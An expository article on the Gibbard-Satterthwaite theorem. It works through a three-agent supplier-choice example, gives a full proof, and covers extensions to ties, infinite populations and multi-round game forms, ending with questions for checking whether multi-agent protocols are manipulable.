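# The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and whether multi-agent protocols must be manipulable

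## Decision rules, preferences and manipulation

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is a result in social choice theory, the study of how groups turn their members' preferences into one decision. The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved it in the early 1970s. They showed, roughly, that under any fixed rule for choosing among three or more options, a member can sometimes get an outcome it prefers by misreporting its preferences, unless the rule lets one member decide alone. The question came from the study of elections, but the result applies equally to a committee that picks a contractor and to a set of computer programs that must settle on one plan.

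The *options* are the possible results, of which exactly one will happen. Each *agent*, whether a person, a firm or a program, has a *ranking* of the options from best to worst, without ties. A *profile* consists of one ranking for each agent. A *decision rule* takes the profile that the agents report and returns a single option. Most of the literature calls this a social choice function. Demuynck (2026), in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem*, contrasts it with the more ambitious project of building a complete group ranking, which a group doesn't need if it only has to choose a winner. A *protocol* is any procedure, with one or more rounds, in which the agents' actions determine a result. A decision rule is about the simplest kind of protocol, since each agent acts only once, by reporting a ranking.

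The decision rule uses the rankings that agents report. Nobody running it can check that these match the rankings the agents actually hold, and all the difficulties that follow arise because the two can differ.

### The supplier example

A company must choose one of three suppliers, A, B and C. Three agents named Cost, Security and Speed share the decision, and each has its own objective. Their true preferences are as follows.

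| Agent | True ranking | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | A, B, C | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Security | B, A, C | 5 | 8 | 0 |
| Speed | C, B, A | 0 | 4 | 9 |

The values show how strongly each agent prefers each supplier. The two rules below use only the rankings, but the values let us measure how much an agent gains from a misreport. Each agent has its own scale, so Cost's 10 and Security's 8 are not comparable without a further assumption. When two suppliers tie, the one with the earlier letter wins.

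Under *plurality*, each agent gives one point to its first choice, and the option with the most points wins. The *Borda* rule, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses the whole ranking. With three options, each agent gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last.

Under plurality, if all three agents report honestly, each supplier gets one vote and A wins the tie. A is Speed's last choice, worth 0 to it. Speed's favourite, C, cannot win given the other two votes, but if Speed votes for B, its second choice, B wins by two votes to one and Speed gets 4. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, by Conitzer and Walsh, opens with an election of exactly this form.

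Manipulation is still possible under Borda, even though it uses the full rankings and plurality counts only first choices. Here, Speed no longer has a reason to lie, but Cost does. Each sum below lists the points from Cost, Security and Speed in that order.

| Supplier | All honest | Cost reports A, C, B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| B | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 2 + 1 = 3 |
| C | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 | 1 + 0 + 2 = 3 |
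| Winner | B | A, on the tie-break |

Honest reports make B the winner, which is worth 6 to Cost. Cost's false report produces a three-way tie, which A wins, and Cost gets 10. The false report leaves A's score at 3 and moves one point from B to C, a supplier Cost does not want. It still ranks A above B, as Cost's true ranking does, and misstates only C's position.

### What it means for a rule to be strategyproof

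Both cases fit one definition. In it, f is the decision rule, R is an agent's true ranking, R′ is some other ranking, and S is the reports of all the other agents. The agent can *manipulate* the rule at the profile (R, S) if there is an R′ for which R ranks f(R′, S) above f(R, S). The other reports stay fixed, so the definition concerns one agent acting alone. It also implies no moral judgment. Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" purely as a technical term and allow that much strategic voting is not manipulative in the ordinary sense.

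A rule is *strategyproof* if no agent can manipulate it at any profile that the rule must handle. This standard is severe because, as Azevedo and Budish (2016) point out in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, a rule fails it if a single agent can gain a tiny amount at a single profile. Plurality fails because of Speed's one profitable misreport, even though nobody has a reason to lie when two of the three agents share a favourite. Borda fails because of Cost's misreport.

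Under a strategyproof rule, no agent can gain by misreporting its ranking. This holds even if the other agents misreport theirs, because whatever they report could have been somebody's true rankings. Honesty is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it serves the agent at least as well as any other strategy, whatever the others do. An agent can ignore the rest of the group when it decides what to report.

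How much a rule can achieve depends on its *domain*, the set of profiles it must handle. There are six ways to rank three suppliers, so three agents can produce 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. If the rule must return an answer for all of them, its domain is *unrestricted*. Suppose instead that B lies between A and C in both price and delivery time, and everybody knows that no agent could sensibly rank it last. Each agent then has only four possible rankings, which leaves 64 profiles. Cost's false report of A, C, B is no longer admissible, so this manipulation is no longer possible.

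Strategyproof rules exist on the unrestricted domain, but the obvious ones are unattractive. Shah and Micha name two in slides for a computer science course at Toronto. One is to let a single agent decide. If the company always buys from the supplier that Cost ranks first, Cost has no reason to lie and the other two agents cannot change the result. Cost is then a *dictator*, an agent whose favourite among the possible results wins at every profile. Cost also gets its favourite under honest plurality in the example, but it would lose if Security and Speed both put B first, so plurality has no dictator. Unlike dictatorship, plurality and Borda are *anonymous*, meaning that the result stays the same if two agents swap their reports.

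The other rule on Shah and Micha's slides always returns the same option, such as "always buy from A". This constant rule is strategyproof because the agents' reports don't affect the outcome. Another rule removes C from the list and takes a majority vote between A and B. No agent can gain by voting for the one it likes less, so this rule is strategyproof too, and it treats the agents alike. However, C loses even when all three agents rank it first. A rule is *onto* if every option wins at some profile. Plurality, Borda and Cost's dictatorship are onto, while the constant rule and the A-or-B vote are not.

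### Why a designer would care

Suppose Speed votes for B, and the company later reviews the record of two votes for B, one for A and none for C. It would naturally conclude that nobody wanted C, and might well leave C out of the next round, even though C was one agent's favourite by a wide margin. Once a rule rewards misreports, the people who run it can no longer assume that the reports are sincere, even if the result is good. Conitzer and Walsh describe a worse case, in which an option that almost everybody likes loses because each voter expects the others to vote for something else. This can happen even when every voter knows that the option is popular, so long as they do not know that the others know it.

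Manipulation also takes work, because an agent has to find out or guess what the others will do. Speed's vote for B helps only because Cost names A and Security names B. Had Security named C, an honest vote from Speed would have won the contract for C, while a vote for B would have produced a three-way tie and a win for A. Guesses can go badly wrong when several agents make them at once. Under Borda, suppose Cost reports A, C, B as before, and Security, as a precaution against A, reports B, C, A. A then scores 2, B scores 3 and C scores 4, so the two agents end up with the supplier they both rank last. Conitzer and Walsh compare the effort of manipulation to a tragedy of the commons, in which everyone would be better off if nobody put effort into strategy, but each agent does better by doing so. Azevedo and Budish see the removal of this guesswork as one of the main attractions of strategyproof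 rules, along with predictions that do not depend on what the agents believe about one another.

Borda gives Cost the same formal power as an agent that cannot do the arithmetic, but Cost gets more out of it. Charles Dodgson, the Oxford logician better known as Lewis Carroll, complained about this in the nineteenth century. In a passage reproduced in Pacuit (2012), *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, he objected to voting as "a game of skill" and preferred that elections follow the wishes of the majority rather than those of the best players.

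Azevedo and Budish credit strategyproofness with a central role in redesigning school admissions in several cities, the market that matches American medical graduates to residencies, and kidney exchanges. Not everyone accepts that manipulation is harmful, and Conitzer and Walsh cite political theorists who argue that supporters of democracy need not worry about it.

### From a conjecture to a theorem

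Borda knew his rule had this weakness and replied, in a remark Pacuit quotes, that he meant the rule only for honest men. Pacuit gives an example with seven voters, three of whom truly rank B, A, C. If those three move A to the bottom of their ballots, B wins instead of A. This is the same manipulation Cost used, on a larger scale. For a long time, people who noticed such cases could treat them as defects of particular rules and hope that someone would find a better one.

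In 1961, Michael Dummett, an Oxford philosopher, and Robin Farquharson, a young voting theorist, wrote that it seemed unlikely any voting procedure could always deny an advantage to strategic voters. They made this remark in the opening pages of an article in *Econometrica* that was mainly about the conditions under which some option can beat every other by majority vote. Salles, in *Michael Dummett on Social Choice and Voting*, identifies the remark as a clear statement of the later theorem.

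Neither of them proved it. In *An Interview with Michael Dummett* (Fara and Salles, 2004), Dummett said he had assumed that a proof would be "frightfully difficult" and never tried. He learned that others had succeeded only when he was preparing his own book on voting and read a history of the subject by the economist Amartya Sen. Sen's account named Gibbard and Satterthwaite but did not include the argument, so Dummett worked out a proof himself. He said he was extremely annoyed to realise he could have done it at any time. He put the result in his book because some advocates of the single transferable vote, a system that eliminates weak candidates round by round, had claimed that nobody could gain from strategic voting under it. Dummett thought that people who believed such a system possible would approach the whole question wrongly.

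*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) contains the first published proof. Gibbard confirmed the conjecture for all significant voting systems that do not involve chance by proving a broader result about *game forms*. A game form specifies the actions open to each agent and the result of every combination of actions, but not the agents' preferences. Gibbard showed that only a trivial game form can guarantee every agent a dominant strategy whatever the agents' preferences are. His argument therefore also applies to procedures in which agents do not submit rankings.

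Satterthwaite had reached the theorem on his own in his doctoral thesis at the University of Wisconsin. According to WhyDoMath's *From Impossibility to Possibilities*, he could not publish it in that form because a journal had already accepted Gibbard's article. The version he published in 1975 connected the result to Arrow's theorem, an earlier impossibility result about group rankings. Eichinger (2009) adds in *Mark Allen Satterthwaite* that Satterthwaite wrote this paper after reading Gibbard's proof, so the independent discovery that textbooks mention is the one in his thesis.

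Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved that if a decision rule must handle every profile, and at least three options can win, then either the rule has a dictator or some agent can manipulate it at some profile. In the supplier example, a rule for three agents and three suppliers assigns one of three winners to each of 216 profiles, so there are 3^216 possible rules, a number with 104 digits. Only three of them are both onto and strategyproof, and each of those always picks the first choice of one agent (Cost, Security or Speed).

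## The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem and its proof

The supplier example has 3^216 possible rules, too many to check one at a time to confirm that only the three dictatorships are both onto and strategyproof. The proof below uses only a handful of profiles and works for any finite number of agents and any finite set of three or more options.

### The exact statement

> Suppose there are finitely many agents and a finite number of options, at least three. Let f be a decision rule that returns exactly one option, without using chance, for every profile of strict rankings. If f is onto and strategyproof, then f has a dictator.

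The converse also holds, since every dictatorship is onto and strategyproof.

In Conitzer and Walsh's wording of the theorem, any rule with three or more options and an unrestricted domain must have a dictator, be "imposing", meaning that some option never wins, or be open to manipulation. A designer cannot get around the theorem by adding a dummy option that never wins, because Satterthwaite's own version, as Eichinger (2009) presents it in *Strategy-Proofness and Arrow's Conditions*, requires only that at least three options can win. If such a rule can't be manipulated, it has a dictator, who always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

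Suppose the company's form lists a fourth supplier, D, and the rule is strategyproof and never selects D, though A, B and C can all win. Suppose Cost then changes its report only by moving D. If this changed the winner from, say, A to B, Cost would have to rank A above B in its old ranking, since otherwise it would gain by switching to the new one. It would also have to rank B above A in its new ranking, since otherwise it would gain by switching back. But Cost moved only D, so both rankings put A and B in the same order, and the winner can't change. The same argument applies to every agent, so where the agents place D never matters. The rule therefore works as an onto rule for A, B and C, and by the theorem it has a dictator. The dictator gets its favorite of those three, which is its second choice if it ranks D first.

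### Strategyproof rules are monotonic

The proof follows Reny's *Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem* (2001), which adapts a device that John Geanakoplos used to prove Arrow's theorem. The proof starts by replacing strategyproofness, which is about incentives, with a condition stated only in terms of rankings and winners.

An option *loses ground* between two profiles if some agent ranks it above another option in the old profile and below that option in the new one. A rule is *monotonic* if the winner still wins after every change of profile in which it loses no ground. Agents may reorder the other options freely, as long as no option overtakes the winner in any agent's ranking.

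*Strategic Manipulation in Voting* (Endriss, 2024) calls this condition strong monotonicity. In the weaker, everyday sense, a rule is monotonic if a winner still wins when someone moves it up and changes nothing else. Plurality and Borda are monotonic in this weaker sense but not strongly monotonic. Under Borda, A wins when Cost reports A, C, B, Security reports B, A, C and Speed reports C, B, A. If Cost then swaps B and C, reversing its manipulation from the supplier example, B wins, even though A is still first in Cost's ranking and has lost no ground in any ranking.

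Every strategyproof rule is monotonic. Suppose A wins at some profile, and one agent changes its ranking from R to R′ so that every option ranked below A in R is still below A in R′. Suppose the winner changes to another option, B.

1. An agent whose true ranking is R gets A by reporting honestly and B by reporting R′. Since it cannot gain by misreporting, R ranks A above B.
2. A loses no ground between R and R′, so R′ also ranks A above B.
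3. An agent whose true ranking is R′ therefore gets B by honesty and the better option A by reporting R. That is a manipulation, which contradicts the assumption that the rule is strategyproof.

So A still wins. If several agents change their rankings, apply the argument to each of them in turn.

### If everyone ranks an option first, it wins

Because the rule is onto, any option A wins at some profile. If every agent then moves A to the top of its ranking, A still wins, because no option has moved above it in any agent's ranking. For the same reason, A still wins however the agents then rearrange the options below it. These two steps can produce every profile in which all agents rank A first, so A wins at all of them.

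Two further facts follow, and the rest of the proof depends on both.

If every agent ranks C above B, then B does not win. Suppose B did win, and every agent then moved C to the top of its ranking. C was already above B in every ranking, so the move puts nothing new above B, and B still wins. But every agent now ranks C first, so C must win, which is a contradiction.

Suppose A or B wins, and one or more agents who rank A and B next to each other then swap the two. The winner must still be A or B. If another option C won, the agents could swap A and B back without moving C below any option they had ranked it above. C would then also win at the original profile, which contradicts the assumption that A or B won there.

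### Finding the pivotal agent

The agents can be taken in any order, for instance Cost, Security, Speed. In the starting profile, every agent ranks A first and B last, so A wins. Cost then raises B one place at a time. As long as B is below A, no alternative overtakes A, so A still wins. When B passes A, Cost has swapped two adjacent alternatives, so the winner either remains A or becomes B. If A still wins, Security raises B in the same way, and then Speed does if A wins again.

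Once all three agents have done this, they all rank B first and B wins. The winner must therefore have changed from A to B when one of them did it. Reny calls this agent *pivotal*. Which agent is pivotal depends on the rule, and the table assumes it is Security. Profiles 1 and 2 show the rankings just before and just after Security puts B above A.

| Profile | Cost | Security | Speed | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
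| 1 | B, A, C | A, B, C | A, C, B | A |
| 2 | B, A, C | B, A, C | A, C, B | B |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, A, C | C, A, B | B |
| 4 | B, C, A | A, B, C | C, A, B | A |
| 5 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, A, B | A |
| 6 | C, B, A | A, C, B | C, B, A | A |

### The pivotal agent is a dictator

So far, Security has only decided between A and B at one profile. This is not much power, since some agent is always pivotal in this sense under majority voting too. In the remaining profiles, the other two agents rank A lower and lower, but A still wins as long as Security ranks it first.

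From profile 2 to profile 3, Cost and Speed move A down. Cost still ranks B first and Speed still ranks it last, so no option has moved above B and B still wins.

Profile 4 differs from profile 3 only in that Security swaps B and A, so the winner in profile 4 is A or B. If it were B, then B would also have to win in profile 1, because every agent ranks B above exactly the same options in both profiles. But A wins in profile 1, so A wins in profile 4.

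In profile 5, Cost and Security have each swapped B and C. A is still last for Cost, first for Security and above only B for Speed. Nothing has moved above A in any ranking, so A wins.

Speed then swaps A and B, which gives profile 6. The winner is again A or B. All three agents now rank C above B, so B cannot win, and the winner is A.

In profile 6, Security ranks A first, while Cost and Speed rank it last. Cost and Speed cannot rank A any lower, so A still wins in any profile where Security ranks A first, whatever the other two report.

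The same argument works for B and C, so for each option, some agent gets that option whenever it ranks it first. These must all be the same agent. If Security always got A by ranking it first and Speed always got B by ranking it first, then A and B would both have to win when Security ranks A first and Speed ranks B first, but the rule picks only one option. A single agent therefore always gets its first choice, which makes it a dictator.

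With more agents, everyone before the pivotal agent in the order reports what Cost reports in the table, and everyone after reports what Speed reports. If the pivotal agent comes first or last, one of those groups is empty, and the argument still holds. Extra options go next to C in the first four profiles. In the last two, they go at the top of Cost's and Speed's rankings and at the bottom of Security's.

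Plurality, with ties going to the earlier letter, produces the table's winners at profiles 1 to 4. At profile 5, Cost and Speed both rank C first, so C wins instead of A. This failure gives Cost a way to manipulate the rule. At profile 4, Cost's true ranking is B, C, A and it gets A, its last choice, but by reporting C, B, A it would get C. Borda departs from the table even earlier, while the agents are still raising B. If Cost and Security report B, A, C and Speed reports A, C, B, then A and B tie on four points and A wins. When Speed raises B from last place to second, still below A, B wins with five points.

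### Two options, or only two that can win

The step from profile 4 to profile 5 requires a third option. If the company is choosing only between A and B, the proof gets no further than showing that a pivotal agent exists, and majority voting is a strategyproof rule without a dictator.

The theorem does not apply to the earlier rule that ignores C and takes a majority vote between A and B, because that rule is not onto. Any rule for two fixed options is strategyproof if an extra vote for an option can never make that option lose. "Buy from A unless all three agents prefer B" and "buy from B only if Cost and at least one other agent prefer it" both meet this condition. A rule that chose B whenever an odd number of agents voted for it would not, since a second vote for B would give the contract to A. The lecture notes *Mechanism Design* are therefore too narrow in presenting dictatorship and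 majority voting between two fixed options as the only strategyproof rules.

The two options have to be fixed in advance. Suppose the company strikes out whichever supplier Cost ranks last and then takes a majority vote between the other two. Although the agents only vote on a pair, all three suppliers can win and no agent is a dictator, so by the theorem some agent can manipulate the rule. Here that agent is Cost. If it reports honestly, it eliminates C, and B beats A by two votes to one. If it reports A, C, B, it eliminates B, and A beats C by two votes to one. Cost gets 10 instead of 6 with the same false report that worked under Borda.

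### Infinitely many agents

With infinitely many agents, a rule can be onto and strategyproof and have no dictator. For example, if the agents are choosing among suppliers A, B and C, at least one supplier must be ranked first by infinitely many agents. The rule chooses that supplier, or the alphabetically first if there are several. Every supplier can win, and no agent can manipulate the rule or dictate the outcome, because changing one report never changes which suppliers infinitely many agents rank first. The proof for finitely many agents relies on changing their reports one at a time until all have changed, and with infinitely many agents that process never finishes.

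An infinite group can still manipulate this rule. Suppose every second agent ranks the options B, A, C and the rest rank them C, A, B. If all agents name their first choices, B wins. If the agents who prefer C all name A instead, A wins, which they prefer to B.

A more robust construction uses an *ultrafilter*, which classifies every group of agents as large or not large. The group of all agents is large, the overlap of two large groups is large, and if a group is large, the group of everyone else is not, and vice versa. The rule chooses the option whose first-place supporters form a large group, and there is always exactly one such option. Even an infinite group cannot manipulate this rule, because agents who would prefer another result are not among the winner's supporters, and those supporters remain a large group whatever the others report.

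Calling a group large exactly when it contains Cost gives an ultrafilter that makes Cost a dictator. *Differentiating Infinite Voting Populations using Ultrafilters* (2016) notes that ultrafilters of this kind, called "principal", correspond to single agents. Every ultrafilter is principal when there are finitely many agents, but non-principal ultrafilters also exist when there are infinitely many. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), Peter Fishburn was the first to use non-principal ultrafilters to build group rankings without a dictator.

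Probably no one could run such a rule. *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* (2023) points out that the usual axioms of set theory do not prove that non-principal ultrafilters exist unless one adds some form of the axiom of choice. It also cites Mihara's result on infinite societies whose coalitions are the sets that a program can decide. In such a society, any method of forming group rankings without a dictator could be used to solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops, which no program can solve.

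### Rankings with ties

Real agents are often indifferent between some of the options. *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009) reproduces Gibbard's definitions, which allow for this. The theorem still holds, with a slightly weaker definition of a dictator.

Suppose a strategyproof rule accepts rankings with ties and at least three options can win. If an option X wins at some profile, it still wins when the agents switch one by one to strict rankings with X on top. Otherwise, an agent whose switch made X lose could get X back by reporting its old ranking, and the rule would not be strategyproof. So the same options can win when all reports are strict, and by the theorem some agent is a dictator for strict reports. Suppose that agent is Cost.

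Now suppose X wins at a profile with ties, although it is not one of Cost's favourites among the options that can win. If Security and Speed switch to strict rankings with X at the top, X still wins, as before. If Cost then reports a strict ranking with one of its favourites at the top, all three reports are strict, so Cost gets that favourite. Cost has manipulated the rule, which is impossible. The winner is therefore always one of Cost's favourites among those options.

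The other agents may influence the choice when Cost is indifferent. The company could let Security choose among Cost's favourites, and this rule is strategyproof. However, a dictator in this weaker sense no longer guarantees strategyproofness. If Cost is indifferent among all three suppliers and the other two agents choose by Borda count, one of them can sometimes gain by misreporting.

A different kind of tie arises when the rule itself returns several winners. Endriss calls the theorem's restriction to rules with a single winner problematic, because no natural voting rule always produces a single winner without a separate tie-break. To define manipulation when there can be several winners, we have to specify how agents compare sets of winners. An optimist judges a set by the best option in it and a pessimist by the worst. Without a tie-break, honest plurality in the supplier example returns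 all three suppliers. If Speed is a pessimist, it judges this tie by A, its worst option, and gains by voting for B, which then wins alone. If Speed is an optimist, it judges the tie by C, its best option, and has no reason to switch.

Endriss presents a theorem by John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz for this setting. If there are at least three options, each is the sole winner at some profile, and neither optimists nor pessimists can ever manipulate the rule, then some agent's first choice is always among the winners. This is a much weaker conclusion than dictatorship, since it can hold for several agents at once. It holds for all of them under the rule that returns every agent's first choice. But in the supplier example that rule returns A, B and C, so the company still has to pick one.

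The last two assumptions are that agents may report any ranking and that the rule doesn't use chance. The proof begins with a profile in which everyone ranks B last, which cannot occur if B lies between A and C and no one could sensibly rank it last. On such *single-peaked* domains, good strategyproof rules exist. If chance is allowed, a rule that picks an agent at random and selects that agent's first choice also gives nobody a reason to lie.

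### The link with Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 is about procedures that turn a profile into a complete group ranking. Arrow imposed two main conditions. The group ranking must place one option above another whenever every agent does, and the group's order of any two options must depend only on how each agent orders those two (*independence of irrelevant alternatives*). With three or more options and finitely many agents, every procedure that meets both conditions copies the strict preferences of one fixed agent.

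Gibbard derived his theorem from Arrow's. Vlek outlines the construction, which turns a strategyproof rule for picking winners into a procedure for ranking. To compare A with B at a given profile, the procedure moves both to the top of every agent's ranking, keeps each agent's order of the two, and puts everything else below in a fixed order. It then applies the rule, and if A wins, the group ranks A above B. Repeating this for every pair gives the group's ranking. Gibbard's version also handles indifference, but for strict rankings and an onto rule, monotonicity is enough to show that the construction works.

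- If every agent ranks A above B, then A is first in every ranking after the move, so it wins the comparison.
- The order of the other options is fixed, so the comparison depends only on how the agents order A and B. This is Arrow's independence condition.
- The comparisons never go round in a circle. Move A, B and C together to the top of every ranking, keeping each agent's order of the three. One of them wins, say A. If the agents now move C below A and B, A loses no ground and still wins, so A beats B. By the same reasoning A beats C. Among any three options, then, one beats both of the others.

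By Arrow's theorem, the group ranking has a dictator, say Cost. Suppose Cost ranks A first but the original rule picks B. If we move A and B to the top of every ranking, keeping their order, no option that was below B rises above it, so B still wins. The group therefore ranks B above A. But Cost ranks A above B, which contradicts Cost being the dictator of the group ranking. So Cost is also a dictator for the original rule.

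When the construction starts from a rule that agents can manipulate, it may not produce a ranking. For example, suppose Cost reports A, B, C; Security reports B, C, A; and Speed reports C, A, B. Using Borda on each pair in turn, the construction puts A above B, B above C and C above A, which is a cycle and so not a ranking.

Vlek notes that the economist William Vickrey had already observed in 1960 that independence and a condition called positive association together prevent manipulation, and had conjectured that the converse also holds. Gibbard confirmed the conjecture. Satterthwaite then showed that constructing a strategyproof rule is equivalent to constructing a group ranking that meets Arrow's conditions. Eichinger reports that Satterthwaite saw this as a new justification for those conditions. This is a substantial point in their favour, because independence is the condition that Arrow's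 critics most often want to drop. They can still reject it as a principle for group rankings, but they cannot avoid it if they want a strategyproof rule for three or more options on an unrestricted domain.

Reny proves Arrow's theorem and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem in parallel columns that match almost line by line, and concludes that their logical foundations are identical. In the column on decision rules, Reny proves Eitan Muller and Satterthwaite's result that, with at least three options, any onto and monotonic rule has a dictator. Endriss places this result between the other two, since one can derive it from Arrow's theorem and then use it to derive the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem.

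The Muller–Satterthwaite theorem also limits designers who are willing to give up dominant strategies. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. Reny, crediting Eric Maskin, notes that any decision rule a protocol implements through its Nash equilibria is monotonic. The theorem therefore implies that, on the unrestricted domain, any onto rule with three or more options that a designer can implement this way has a dictator.

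### Other proofs

Mathematicians have kept finding new proofs of the theorem, some of which give a different sense of why it holds. Ninjbat (2018), in *A Missing Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, uses *decisive* groups. A group is decisive if its members get any option that they all rank first. All the agents together form a decisive group, and Ninjbat proves that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller one. Since there are finitely many agents, repeating this step leads to a single decisive agent.

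Demuynck gives a proof by the economist Arunava Sen that first establishes the theorem for two agents. With more agents, it treats two of them as if they always submitted the same ranking, which reduces the problem to one with fewer agents. In *A Topological Proof of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem*, Baryshnikov and Root (2023) represent profiles and options as geometric spaces and a monotonic rule as a continuous map from one to the other. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow (2009) used a computer to check two proofs of Arrow's theorem and a derivation of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's, and discussed gaps in the published literature.

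### What does not follow from the theorem

A single manipulable profile is enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem doesn't show that agents can manipulate a rule without a dictator at every profile, or at most of them, though readers often take it to mean this.

Suppose the company always buys from Cost's first choice, with one exception. If Cost reports A, B, C and both of the others report B, A, C, it buys from B. Because of the exception, Cost is no longer a dictator, so by the theorem some agent must be able to manipulate the rule. This is possible at only five of the 216 profiles. One is the exceptional profile, where Cost can get A by reporting A, C, B. At the other four, Cost reports A, B, C, one of the other agents reports B, A, C, and the remaining agent's true ranking is B, C, A or C, B, A. That agent can get B instead of A by reporting B, A, C.

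The supplier example is one of those five profiles. Speed's true ranking is C, B, A. If Speed reports it honestly, the outcome is A, but if Speed reports B, A, C, the outcome is B, which it prefers. How often such profiles arise under rules used in practice varies greatly from rule to rule.

It also doesn't follow that agents will manipulate when they can. Vlek lists ignorance, integrity and stupidity as reasons they might not, and quotes a handbook of political philosophy that calls the ignorance and stupidity in question "just the ordinary conditions of human existence". Under plurality, voting for B can backfire if Speed has guessed the other votes wrongly, so a cautious agent may prefer to be honest. Under the rule with one exception, Speed does not have to guess. A report of B, A, C changes the result only at the exceptional profile, where it replaces A with B, which Speed prefers. Speed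 can therefore always submit this report without risk, even though the rule can be manipulated at very few profiles.

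## How to tell whether the theorem covers a given protocol

Few real protocols ask agents for a complete ranking. Instead, agents bid, veto, exchange messages over several rounds or vote on two options at a time. Gibbard's broader theorem about game forms covers these procedures too, as long as they don't use chance.

### Game forms

Gibbard calls the actions open to an agent in a game form its *strategies*. Each strategy is a complete plan for what the agent will do at every point where it might have to act, given what it has seen by then, so a game form can represent a protocol with many rounds. However long the agents talk, we can imagine each one writing down its whole plan in advance and handing it to a clerk, who carries out all the plans and announces the result.

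Suppose Cost strikes one of three suppliers off the list, Security then strikes off another, and the company buys from the one that remains. Cost has three strategies, one for each supplier it could strike. Security has eight, because its strategy must cover each of the three pairs that Cost could leave, with two choices for each pair.

Vlek sets out Gibbard's remaining definitions. A game form is *straightforward* if every agent has a dominant strategy for every ranking it might hold. A dictator is an agent that has, for each possible result, a strategy that secures this result whatever the others do. The general theorem is short:

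> Every straightforward game form with at least three possible results has a dictator.

The veto protocol has no dictator, since Cost cannot choose between the last two suppliers and Security cannot bring back the one that Cost struck. All three suppliers can win, so the protocol is not straightforward. Cost, which ranks A, B, C, is the agent without a dominant strategy. If Security ranks B, A, C, as in the supplier example, Cost should strike B, because Security will then strike C and leave A. If Security ranks C, B, A, striking B would leave Cost with C, its last choice, so Cost should strike C to get B.

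None of Cost's possible strikes is a lie. As Vlek notes, a game form does not specify which strategy would be honest, so the earlier definition of manipulation doesn't apply to it until somebody adds that information. Calling such a protocol manipulable means that some agent, for some ranking, has no plan that is best whatever the others do, so it has to predict what they will do.

### The revelation argument

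Since we already have a proof for rankings, we can derive the general theorem from it, using a construction from Gibbard's own proof.

We can turn any straightforward protocol with at least three possible results into a decision rule. For each agent and each ranking, we pick one strategy that is dominant for an agent with that ranking. The agents then report rankings to a clerk, who plays the chosen strategies for them in the original protocol. Economists call this a revelation argument, because under the new rule agents only have to reveal their preferences.

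1. The new rule is strategyproof. A false report makes the clerk play a different strategy, and the strategy for the agent's true ranking already does at least as well as any other.
2. Every result that could occur before can still occur. Suppose some combination of strategies leads to A. Replace Cost's strategy with the one the clerk would play if Cost ranked A first. That strategy is dominant for such a ranking, so the result must be at least as good as A, which means it is still A. Do the same for Security and then for Speed. The rule therefore picks A when all three agents rank it first.
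3. The rule accepts every ranking and has at least three possible results, so by the theorem for rankings it has a dictator. Suppose this is Cost.
4. Cost is also a dictator in the original protocol. Suppose Cost plays its dominant strategy for a ranking with A first, but the other agents' strategies lead to B. Replace those strategies, one agent at a time, with the ones the clerk would play if that agent ranked B first. By the reasoning in step 2, the result stays B. But the clerk's rule would now be choosing B although Cost ranks A first, which contradicts step 3.

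The argument works for any number of rounds and any kind of message, since it uses only the strategies and their results.

### A protocol with two rounds

Suppose the three agents vote between A and B, and then between the winner and C. In the supplier example, B beats A with the votes of Security and Speed, and then beats C with the votes of Cost and Security. Nobody can gain by voting differently. Security already gets its favourite. Cost already votes for A, its favourite, in round one and is outvoted. Speed could put A into round two by voting for it over B, but A would also beat C, and Speed likes A even less than B.

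The result is different if Cost ranks A, B, C, Security ranks B, C, A and Speed ranks C, A, B.

| | Round one, A against B | Round two | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vote honestly | A wins with Cost and Speed | C beats A with Security and Speed | C |
| Cost votes for B | B wins with Cost and Security | B beats C with Cost and Security | B |

Cost gets its second choice instead of its last by voting for B in round one. The protocol has three possible results and no dictator, so Gibbard's theorem implies that a case like this exists. Having a clerk collect rankings and cast honest votes on the agents' behalf doesn't prevent this, because Cost can then report the ranking B, A, C and get the same result.

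These rankings produced a cycle in the discussion of Arrow's theorem, and majority voting on each pair gives the same cycle here. As a result, the supplier that enters last always wins if everybody votes honestly, so whoever sets the order of the votes has a good deal of power.

### Questions to ask about a protocol

The following questions, taken in order, are a practical way to check the theorem's conditions.

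1. Who are the agents? Count everyone whose actions affect the result and who cares which result occurs. A coordinator that only applies a fixed rule is part of the protocol. If it has aims of its own and can set the order of votes or decide which proposals go forward, it is an agent too, even if it never votes.

2. Do their objectives conflict? If all the agents have the same ranking and the protocol returns the option they all put first, nobody can gain by misreporting. Agents with a common objective may still disagree about which option serves it, but then each wants the group to find the right answer, even if that isn't the one it proposed.

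3. Are the objectives private? If the designer can verify every agent's ranking, the protocol doesn't have to ask for it. A company that wrote the instructions for Cost, Security and Speed could try to compute its choice from those instructions. This is only as reliable as the assumption that the programs pursue the objectives they were given, and a program's preferences may change with its prompt.

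4. Can three or more results occur? Count what can actually happen, and treat two results as different if any agent cares about the difference. "Approve", "reject" and "no agreement by the deadline" make three. A protocol with two possible results can be straightforward, but it need not be. Suppose the agents vote aloud between A and B, Cost goes first, and the other two plan to vote against whatever Cost votes for. Cost then gets A by voting for B. Simultaneous votes rule out such plans, and honest majority voting between two options is then dominant.

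5. Is every ranking possible? Good protocols sometimes exist when agents' actual preferences are limited. Limiting what agents may write on the form does not have the same effect. If the form rejects rankings that put B last, an agent that does rank B last still has to submit something. The protocol is then a game form with fewer strategies, and Gibbard's theorem covers it as before.

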